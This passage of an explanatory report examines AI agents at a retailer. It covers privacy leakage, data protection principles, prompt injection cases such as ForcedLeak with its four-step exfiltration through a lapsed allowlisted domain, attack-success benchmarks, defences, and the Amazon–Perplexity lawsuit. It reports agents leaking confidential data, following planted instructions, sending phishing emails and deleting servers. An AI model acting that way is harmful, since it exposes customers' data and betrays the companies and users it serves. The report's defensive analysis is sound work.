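The agents protected some kinds of data much better than others. On average they leaked credit card information in 17.1% of cases and US social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. A retailer's CRM holds a lot of booking details and customer preferences, and few people would recognise preferences as sensitive from their format alone.

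### One customer's record from the CRM to a campaign report

Unlike a sales email, a marketing task can send information to several recipients. Suppose the manager asks the agent to find people who have bought detergent twice, show them an ad for a new detergent, and report the results. One of these customers, Anna Weber, has a record that contains her name, email address, orders, and a complaint that a detergent gave her a rash.

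The CRM can hide the complaint field and filter the rows so that the agent sees only detergent buyers. These controls cover only the places where the retailer expects sensitive information, so if an employee also mentioned a customer's rash in a delivery note, the agent can still read it.

Software can mask a customer record before it enters the model's context, for example by replacing "Anna Weber" with "customer 4821". The model can still count her orders, but masking misses details that identify her indirectly, such as an unusual order on a known date. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends deciding what data each operation needs. For example, an agent that answers emails can check the grammar without the recipient's name and send the message without analysing its content.

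If an outside company runs the model, that company receives the context with each request. AEPD warns that when an organisation uses one model service for several activities, the service's logs can collect personal data from all of them. It advises a zero-retention policy, under which the provider records the origin and type of each request but not its content. The provider still has to process Anna's data to produce an answer, and the retailer depends on the provider to delete the data as promised.

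The retailer's own logs may contain the same record, because they store queries and results. AEPD describes logs as both a safeguard and a risk. Investigators need them to reconstruct what an agent did, as they did after the Drift theft, but anyone who can read them may learn about Anna's rash. A retention limit reduces the number of old records but doesn't delete copies that someone has already exported. The retailer could also log Anna's customer number and the names of the fields the agent read, without their contents.

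Next, the agent creates the advertising audience. According to *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026), agents can create, update and delete custom audiences, the groups of people an advertiser chooses to target. Advertisers often build these from customer lists. In a statement accompanying the announcement, the data company Snowflake describes combining customers' sales data with Meta's campaign results to find "high-value audiences".

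Advertisers usually hash the list before uploading it, converting each email address into a fixed string of characters that is hard to turn back into the address. This protects Anna if someone intercepts the file, but the platform can still recognise her. As Forvis Mazars' *CNIL issues €3.5 million fine for customer match practices* explains, platforms match uploaded customers to their profiles by hashing their own users' addresses in the same way and looking for identical strings. Meta also lets an advertiser set rules for what an agent may do in an ad account. A rule could stop the agent from changing any audiences, but a rule that allows changes does not establish that Anna consented to this one.

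The agent reports the results to the manager, who may forward them to an agency. To protect customers' privacy, the report can give total sales for each town without naming anyone. Totals can still reveal individual purchases if the groups are small or the reports are frequent.

### Inferring facts from permitted data

Suppose Monday's report shows 11 buyers in Anna's village with total sales of $2,200, and Tuesday's shows 12 buyers and $2,640. Someone who knows that Anna placed her first order on Tuesday can subtract the totals and learn that she spent $440. A rule that hides any group smaller than ten would allow both reports.

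Combining tables has a similar effect. One table may list only order numbers and products, and another only order numbers and delivery names. An agent that is allowed to read both can match the order numbers and find that Anna bought prenatal vitamins. It may then infer that she is pregnant, although neither table records pregnancies. Hiding fields would have helped only if the retailer had anticipated this combination.

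*Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns that agents may infer sensitive information even when their task does not require it. Health data belongs to a special category with stricter legal conditions, so the retailer would need a lawful basis for using the inference as well as for holding the order. The ICO suggests technical measures to restrict such inferences if the retailer doesn't want them. AEPD similarly recommends checking for queries that become revealing when combined.

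A fixed query that returns repeat orders by campaign would remove most of this risk, because the agent would never receive the two tables. Some risk would remain if the campaign itself advertised prenatal vitamins, because any capable model could make the inference from a list of the campaign's buyers.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

UK and EU data-protection law applies to Anna's record but not to the margin on a towel, which the retailer has to protect through its own rules and contracts. Two of its principles matter most for agents. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect and use personal data for a specific purpose that it has explained. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose.

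The ICO identifies a risk that organisations will define the purpose for using data broadly because they don't know in advance which steps an agent will take. "Improving our marketing" could justify reading almost anything in the CRM, while "ranking last quarter's campaigns by repeat orders" requires only a few fields.

The companies and experts ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should start with. Some favoured narrow access that the user widens as the agent proves reliable. Others wanted to give it more information from the beginning because context improves its performance, and the food delivery benchmark gives this view some support. But ICO maintains that an organisation must not give an agent data just because it might be useful later. Adding access only when the agent needs it would satisfy both concerns.

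Replacing an employee with an agent does not necessarily change the legal position. AEPD gives the example of an administrator who books business travel. If an agent queries the same services for the same purpose, the organisation may be processing the same data as before. How the agent gets the information still matters. To check whether an employee is on an event's guest list, an agent could download the list and read everyone's details, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. AEPD points out that a human assistant faces the same choice.

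The retailer remains responsible for what its agent does with personal data, even if nobody anticipated it. It may also have to carry out an impact assessment, a documented analysis of the risks to the people concerned. In the loyalty programme case, CNIL found that the company should have done one before sharing the data. AEPD does not think that every use of an agent requires an assessment, because that depends on what data the agent processes and why.

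These statements have different legal weight. The CNIL's decision is an enforcement action, and the AEPD's document offers guidelines. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO's report is expressly not guidance. The two principles bind the retailer in any case.

### Training the model or restricting it with software

A company could rely on the model to keep information confidential, or use software outside the model to block unwanted flows of information. The argument for relying on the model is that confidentiality often depends on meaning. In the two tasks about renewal risk, a filter that always blocked the score would still block it after the company decided to share it. In a call transcript, one sentence may contain both the delivery date the hotel needs and the discount another hotel received. Software that recognises only field names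 or card numbers can't separate them.

The evidence so far does not support relying on the model alone. Fu and colleagues found that larger models and more reasoning did not solve the problem, and that larger models sometimes leaked more. In the reservation experiment described earlier, by contrast, more reasoning made an agent check for a second record. This may be because an agent can look up a second record, while the norm that makes a detail confidential may not be written down anywhere. People also disagree somewhat, as human reviewers agreed with 82.5% to 95% of the labels they checked in Fu and colleagues' benchmark.

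Small error rates also add up. If an agent leaks something in 0.5% of its messages and sends 1,000 a month, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%,

assuming that the errors are independent. Guo and colleagues observed the effect directly. When they ran each task five times, the share of tasks with a leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. Better training could reduce the rate considerably, but a company that must never disclose a certain field needs a control that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

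Software can keep protected information from the agent when the company can identify that information beforehand. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which the agent receives a demand, presented as coming from a regulator, for the "full package" on a case and has to leave out the protected fields. If the CRM tool removed those fields before returning the record to the agent, no wording of the request could get the agent to reveal their contents.

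The retailer could apply the same idea to the towel negotiation. Instead of giving the agent the margin and the lowest price, it could provide a tool that receives a proposed price and returns only "accept" or "refuse". The agent could still negotiate, but it could not reveal figures it had never received. However, the hotel could learn the lowest price by making a series of offers. If it knows the figure is between $14 and $20, each answer can halve the range, so six offers narrow it to less than ten cents. The tool would therefore need to limit the number of offers from each customer.

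Free text remains difficult to screen. AEPD suggests checking data as it leaves the system, possibly with a small language model, but that model can make mistakes too. The retailer could have an employee read each email that draws on call notes or complaints before the agent sends it. If the employee finds no leak in 300 emails, the true rate could still be about 1%, or about ten leaks in the next 1,000.

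## Hostile instructions and false information in what the agent reads

The retailer's agent reads a lot of text written by people outside the company, including competitors' price pages, product reviews and contact form messages. An attacker can use such text to target the agent without access to its conversation with the manager. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it is enough to place text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email, an API response or a database record.

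### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Ordinary software can keep data and instructions apart. For example, when a shop's website looks up a customer, it can send the database the query and the customer's name separately. If someone types a database command into the name box, the database searches for a customer with that name instead of running the command.

A language model processes the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the text of a web page as one sequence, with no separate channel for data. Markers in the sequence show which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. But training only makes this behavior more likely, and nothing in the model prevents a sentence on a web page from influencing the next tool call.

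The agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads. If a supplier tells customers on its website to use a trade form for orders of more than 100 towels, an agent buying 500 should use the form. If the supplier also tells customers to upload their own customer list before ordering, the agent should refuse. Both instructions come from a stranger, but only the first serves the manager's request, so the agent has to judge each instruction it reads.

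Help Net Security's *Prompt injection is becoming the XSS of the web agent era* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley compare prompt injection to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a trusted website so that it runs in visitors' browsers. Websites can screen what users submit for code, but this doesn't help against prompt injection because the planted text is ordinary language.

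### Planted instructions, false facts and persuasive content

An agent might read a competitor's detergent page before it recommends next month's budgets. Suppose the page contains hidden text instructing AI agents to pause any detergent campaign they manage. This planted instruction works only if the agent obeys it.

The competitor could also leave out the hidden text and advertise a clearance price of $6 for a detergent that it never has in stock. The agent would conclude that a price war has started and recommend cutting the retailer's own campaign. It would be following the manager's instructions, but relying on false information.

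Content can sway the agent even when it is entirely true. For example, an agent choosing a detergent for the retailer to stock may read a wholesaler's listing that opens with the most flattering review and calls the product a favourite of leading shops. The agent may then choose that product even though it ranks third on price and delivery time.

A filter for prompt injection looks for text that tries to direct the agent, so it has a reasonable chance of catching the hidden text. It would pass the $6 price, because a false price looks like a true one and the evidence against it is in the competitor's warehouse. It would also pass the wholesaler's listing, since a filter that blocked favourable descriptions would block nearly every product page. An attacker who knows about the filter can replace an instruction with a false claim. For example, the attacker could post a page saying that the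 manufacturer has recalled the detergent, which might lead the agent to pause the campaign.

People already plant instructions on real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) cites a 2026 report on such web-based injections by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers on a public preprint site that contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. A seller who wants an agent to recommend its product has a similar motive.

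Experiments also suggest that persuasion works on agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had models shop in a mock online store and varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. A product's position on the page affected how often the agents bought it, and the effect differed between models. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those the store endorsed. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to AI buyers, could raise its share of purchases considerably. Newer models may have different preferences, but a seller can run the same experiment on them.

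### ForcedLeak

A company's own CRM can also contain planted instructions. In 2025 the security company Noma Security found a way to get customer data out of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, and named it ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News, it affected companies that used Agentforce together with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns entries in a public web form into leads in the CRM. The attack had four steps:

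1. An outsider fills in the form and writes instructions for the agent in the description field. Salesforce stores the entry as a new lead, and nothing else happens yet.
2. An employee later asks the agent about that lead.
3. The agent retrieves the lead, follows the text in the description and collects other data from the CRM.
4. The agent includes the data in a request for an image from an outside web address. Salesforce restricted such requests to a list of approved domains, but the registration of one domain on the list had lapsed, so anyone could buy it and receive the data.

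Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) confirms that the planted text took effect during employees' normal work. The outsider had no access to the CRM but the agent did, so this is another case of the confused deputy. Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk* reports that Noma's researchers bought the lapsed domain for about $5.

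Noma informed Salesforce on July 28, 2025. By September 8 Salesforce had begun enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents, and it also took back control of the domain. Noma published its findings on September 25. A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

Both fixes block the fourth step. An agent could still follow instructions in the description, for example by giving the employee a false summary of the lead. Salesforce Ben's article therefore also recommends checking form entries for planted instructions and cleaning data from untrusted sources.

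ForcedLeak was a demonstration by researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes what attackers could have stolen, but none of these accounts reports an actual theft. In the Drift incident, thieves took real data without manipulating a model.

### Similar findings in April 2026

Seven months later, another security company, Capsule Security, reported a similar flaw in Agentforce. The attack again began with a lead form that anyone could fill in without signing in. This time, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), the agent sent the lead data by email, which a list of trusted web addresses does not cover. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described". Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reported that Salesforce had also required agents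 to get human confirmation by default before taking email-based actions.

Capsule found a related flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. An outsider could enter text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and get the agent to email customer data to their own address. Capsule reported the flaw on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 15, 2026. Claw Times reported that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving.

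The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered. These findings, too, were researchers' demonstrations, though the title could be read to mean that companies lost data.

### How often attacks on browsing agents succeed

An attack success rate means little unless the reader also knows how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could revise the attack after a failure, and which safeguards were on.

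Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing the company's tests of the model, reports figures for attacks on the model while it browses. The test had 110 scenarios, with ten attempts per scenario. Each scenario included an attack by professional testers that the agent was certain to encounter, and software checked whether the attack succeeded.

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios with a success, safeguards off | Scenarios with a success, auto mode on |
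|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |

Auto mode uses probes to check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs the probes, so the conditions in the middle columns never apply to its users. A retailer that builds its own agent on the model would have to set up comparable checks itself.

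Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, all in ten of the 110 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success (110 × (1 − 0.9736¹⁰)). In the ten scenarios where attacks succeeded, they worked 29% of the time, so an attacker gains more by finding a page that works than by repeating one that doesn't.

When a separate classifier flags a request as possibly about hacking or biological weapons, an earlier Claude model answers in place of Fable 5.1. This happened in 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks, so the safeguard made the agent more vulnerable to hostile instructions.

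The testers developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones. With zero successes in 110 scenarios, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 2.7%, and the result is weaker evidence about attacks designed to defeat auto mode.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much adaptation can matter. The researchers tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks and gave the attacker up to 64 attempts at each. The attacker started with an existing injection and revised the text after each failure until the attack succeeded or the attempts ran out. For four of the seven agents, the table shows the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

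| Model | First attempt | After adaptation | Adapted, aimed at the answer | Adapted, aimed at changing something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 before adaptation, but afterwards attacks succeeded about twice as often on GPT-5.5 as on Sonnet 5. A company that relied on the results from before adaptation would have chosen the more vulnerable model.

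The last two columns matter for an agent that only gives advice. Attackers corrupted Sonnet 5's answer about five times as often as they got it to change something. The retailer's agent cannot change the Google account through the official server, but a web page could still corrupt its recommendation, and the manager might then carry it out herself.

Defences that work against fixed attacks can fail against adapted ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested about ten defences on each of two agents, using pages with deceptive pop-ups. Once adapted, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against each agent. For one agent using a defence called SnapGuard, adaptation raised the attack success rate from 15.9% to 80.6%. Another defence, ICD, gives the agent examples of refusing to enter credentials, so it did better on login pages,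 where attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time. It protected less well against attacks its examples did not cover.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports lower success rates for human attackers in a public competition covering tool use, coding and computer use. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also concealed it from the user, which is a stricter test than most.

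The security company Gray Swan, which organised such competitions, built a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. According to Anthropic's September card, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. For most others, the chance was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish.

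Cheaper models may be less resistant to hostile instructions, which matters to companies that use them for repetitive work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was more vulnerable than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol's resistance to indirect injection. Readers can't rank that figure against the others without knowing how many attempts it covers and whether the attacker adapted.

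At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five commercial browser agents using text in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that the attacks made Anthropic's browser extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge and made Gemini in Chrome delete servers from a user's Amazon cloud account. Google patched every flaw that Zenity reported. The other makers said that they couldn't reproduce some flaws, already knew of them or didn't think they were worth fixing. Demonstrations like these show that an attack can work in a real product, but not how often it succeeds.

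### Training the model and detecting attacks

Developers train models on example attacks to teach them to ignore planted instructions. This costs the retailer nothing extra per request, and it works on wording that no filter anticipated. But the protection is incomplete. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents in a simulated web against attackers that improved during training. When the attacker requested an injection, the original agent completed 41.75% of its tasks. Training for capability raised this to 46.50%, and training against attacks raised it to 49.45%. Even then, the agent's completion rate was about 32 percentage points lower than without an attacker.

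Detection uses a separate classifier to inspect text before the model acts on it. Microsoft combines a detector with "spotlighting", a technique that helps the model recognise untrusted input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The main drawback of detection is false alarms. Suppose the retailer's agent reads 10,000 pages a month and five contain planted instructions. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would raise about five correct alarms and 100 false ones. If the agent skips every flagged page, it loses about 100 harmless pages. If an employee reviews them, she will find an attack in about one of every 21 and may stop looking carefully.

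### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Software can limit what a planted instruction achieves even when the model would obey it. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. The other reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a price, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and blocks any call that would send a value somewhere the company's rules forbid.

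The program might fetch the competitor's detergent page, extract the price, compare it with the retailer's price and report the difference. A hidden instruction to retrieve the customer list has no effect, because the program has no step that reads customer records and the model that processes the text can't add one. But if the price on the page is false, CaMeL passes it on unchanged.

The design works best when the steps are clear beforehand. A request such as "deal with the supplier's email" is harder, because the right steps depend on the email's contents. Someone also has to write rules for where each kind of data may go, and a rule that is too strict blocks legitimate work.

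The Berkeley researchers' system, Prismata, places a filter between the agent and the browser. A model classifies each button, link or form field as belonging to the task or not, using only the user's request and the element's place in the page's structure, which the site's developers wrote. In a sample of more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content, only about 1.2% appeared in that structure for an element the agent could click or fill in. In these cases, Prismata checks for signs such as a "Reviews" heading, then removes the untrusted content or makes it read-only.

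In tests with deceptive pop-ups, Prismata reduced successful attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with the filter and 29.9% without it, or about one in nine fewer. The benefit is large if attacks are common, but the lost tasks are harder to justify if attacks are rare and the possible damage is small. The system also depends on models to label the page correctly. If the manager asks what customers think of a product, the agent still has to read the reviews, including any false ones.

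### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

To steal data, an attacker needs an agent that can read private data, reads text the attacker wrote, and can send something out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In ForcedLeak, the agent could read CRM records, read the attacker's text in a description from a public form, and could send data out through an image request.

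The retailer could avoid the combination by using two agents. One would read competitors' pages but have no access to the CRM or the ad accounts. It would pass a product code and a price to the other, which would have that access but no web connection. Software between them would accept only a known code and a number, since a free-text summary could carry the planted instruction across. However, no single agent could then answer a question such as "Which of our unhappy customers would like this competitor's offer?"

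The channels through which an agent can send information out are easy to overlook. Web addresses and search queries can contain data, so loading an image, opening a link or running a search may send information to whoever runs the site. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses Gemini may open or send information to, because "no detector catches every injection attempt". Where the retailer can't remove a channel, it can restrict the destinations or require an employee to approve each message.

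Preventing an agent from sending out data protects only the data. An agent with Meta's editing tools can still follow a planted instruction to pause a campaign, since this doesn't require sending anything to the attacker. The retailer therefore needs a check on the changes the agent makes as well as on the information it sends out.

### Checking false facts and persuasive content

To catch the false $6 price, the agent needs evidence from outside the page. It could look for the price on a comparison site, check whether the competitor has the detergent in stock, or compare the price with last month's. The second source has to be independent, because a comparison site that copies the competitor's page would repeat the error. These checks take time, and a rule that rejects surprising prices would also reject real clearance prices.

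The retailer can also limit how much of its budget the agent may move based on any one page. If the agent can move at most 5% of a $10,000 budget in response to a single unconfirmed price, a false price can misdirect no more than $500. The retailer would react more slowly to real price cuts, but that is probably acceptable for a monthly budget.

To limit the effect of persuasive content, the manager can set the criteria before the agent reads any listings. An agent choosing a detergent to stock might compare only price per wash, delivery time and return rate, taken from structured fields where possible. It would miss useful details that appear only in a description, such as a new formula for sensitive skin. The manager could also have the agent repeat the choice with the listings in a different order, or with two descriptions rewritten in the same plain style. If the choice changes, presentation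 probably influenced it.

### Training and system design

Some evidence suggests that developers could remove most of their models' vulnerability to prompt injection through training. In Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, attacks on an earlier set of 129 browser scenarios succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, with safeguards off. With auto mode on, none succeeded against Opus 5. The improvement on graphical interfaces was also large. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attackers with 200 attempts broke through Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards. In a comparable test of Fable 5.1 in September, attackers succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%, though the attackers may have differed between the tests. In the public competition, resistance also depended more on the model's family and training than on its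 general capability.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic headline, but the article notes that OpenAI had said the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model in the series, reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

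The argument against relying on training is that attackers improve too. Anthropic's September card reports tests of Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each. Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking on and probes off. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model. Probes reduced this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

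Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real conditions. Shade trained on the scenarios it later attacked, while a real attacker doesn't know the company's setup and risks discovery with every attempt. The test also covered coding, so its figures don't apply directly to browsing. Still, it shows that a low success rate may mean only that the attacker was weak. The target model's training also clearly matters, since the stronger Shade succeeded in just 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 under the same conditions.

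System design can stop even a skilled attacker. If an agent has no tool for reading customer records, no wording on a web page can make it read them. But the design has to be right in every detail. In ForcedLeak, the data left through a domain on Salesforce's approved list because the domain's registration had lapsed.

On balance, the retailer should treat training as a way to make failures rarer and rely on system design to limit the damage they cause. Neither offers much protection against a false price. The retailer can test its own setup by submitting a harmless instruction through its contact form, such as a request to include an unusual word in any summary of the lead. If the word appears in the next summary, the agent is following text from strangers, but its absence shows only that the agent resisted one simple attack.

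## What platforms and websites allow agents to do

Suppose the retailer also sells towels on an online marketplace, and the marketing manager gives her agent the login so it can check every morning how they are selling. She is allowed to use the account, but the terms of service the retailer accepted when it opened the account may forbid automated access. If so, the agent has permission from the user but not from the marketplace's owner. The retailer can grant both permissions for its own CRM, but other companies set the rules for the marketplace, the ad platforms and competitors' websites.

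Before an agent acts on another company's system, the retailer has to ask whether the agent can technically do it, whether the user has authorised it, whether the owner's terms allow it, and whether the law permits it. The answers can differ. If the manager asks only for a report and the agent edits a Meta campaign through Meta's official server, the edit works, but the manager never authorised it. In the French loyalty programme case, the company chose to upload its members' details and the social network accepted them, but the regulator fined the company. The marketplace's owner has not given permission, and the legal position there is less clear. Breaking a website's terms can be a breach of contract without being a crime, and the owner may close the account or sue over the breach.

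### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Comet Assistant. The Assistant can find and order products through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop.

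Amazon's terms limit agents to the public parts of its website and require them to identify themselves, for example in the text a browser sends to describe itself. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's Comet browser worked inside signed-in accounts without identifying itself, so Amazon could not tell its activity from a person's. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they don't look at its advertising.

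Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney decided that Amazon would probably win. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her as writing that Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on Power Ventures, a case in which an appeals court found that a company broke the same law by continuing to enter Facebook accounts, with their users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. The appeals court suspended her order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges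 Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reported that, at a hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. On that view, Perplexity would need Amazon's permission as well as the user's.

On August 4 the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, decided that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that Perplexity itself had probably not done so. Its opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes how the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The servers direct the navigation, but the user's computer connects to Amazon. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person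 for statutory purposes". They also applied the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in this law and to the facts before them, as McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. A court might reach a different result for an agent that runs a browser on its provider's servers, because it would connect to Amazon from there. The judges also wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon could bring claims against users if they are the ones accessing the site. A retailer that sends such an agent to a marketplace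 could therefore be in breach even if the agent's maker is not.

On September 10, the court refused Amazon's request to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with data on Perplexity's own servers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. By December 1, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed,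 Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

The case is still open. The August ruling was a prediction made to decide whether a temporary ban should stand, and no court has given a final judgment on whether Perplexity or its users did anything unlawful.

### Security reasons and commercial motives

An owner can also block an agent without going to court. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to stop offering Amazon through it. According to Constantin, Amazon said Muse did not identify itself, appeared to capture and store customers' login details, and collected data from their accounts. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

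Some of Amazon's security reasons are strong. A screenshot of a signed-in account may show the customer's address and past orders, and Comet sends screenshots to another company's servers. A browsing agent can also follow instructions planted on a page, as the tests described earlier found. When an agent looks like a person, it is harder for Amazon to tell an authorised purchase from a fraudulent one.

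Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It sells advertising on its shopping pages, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product makes that advertising less valuable. One of its complaints about Muse, that agents bypass the personalisation on those pages, has little to do with security. Amazon also has its own shopping agent. It told the court that this agent differs from Perplexity's and that the comparison was a distraction, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

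Both motives can be genuine, so it is more useful to judge each rule by its effects. Requiring agents to identify themselves helps to detect fraud and places little burden on developers. But Amazon can block an agent that identifies itself with a simple filter, so a developer who expects to be blocked has a reason to make the agent look like an ordinary customer. Amazon could encourage honest identification by publishing conditions under which it would admit outside agents. A ban on every outside agent is harder to justify by security alone, although Amazon can test and correct its own agent in ways it can't with someone else's.

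Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which are expected to respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app takes orders in its own marketplace, while the Comet Assistant operates an existing Amazon customer's account. This is closer to asking a person to shop with your login, though the Comet Assistant also sends pictures of the account to an outside company, which a person usually wouldn't do.

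Letting owners use computer-crime law to enforce a veto would affect more than shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in its brief in the case that journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools that rely on users sharing access to their accounts. If a platform's objection made this a crime, the platform could use the law to stop people from investigating it.

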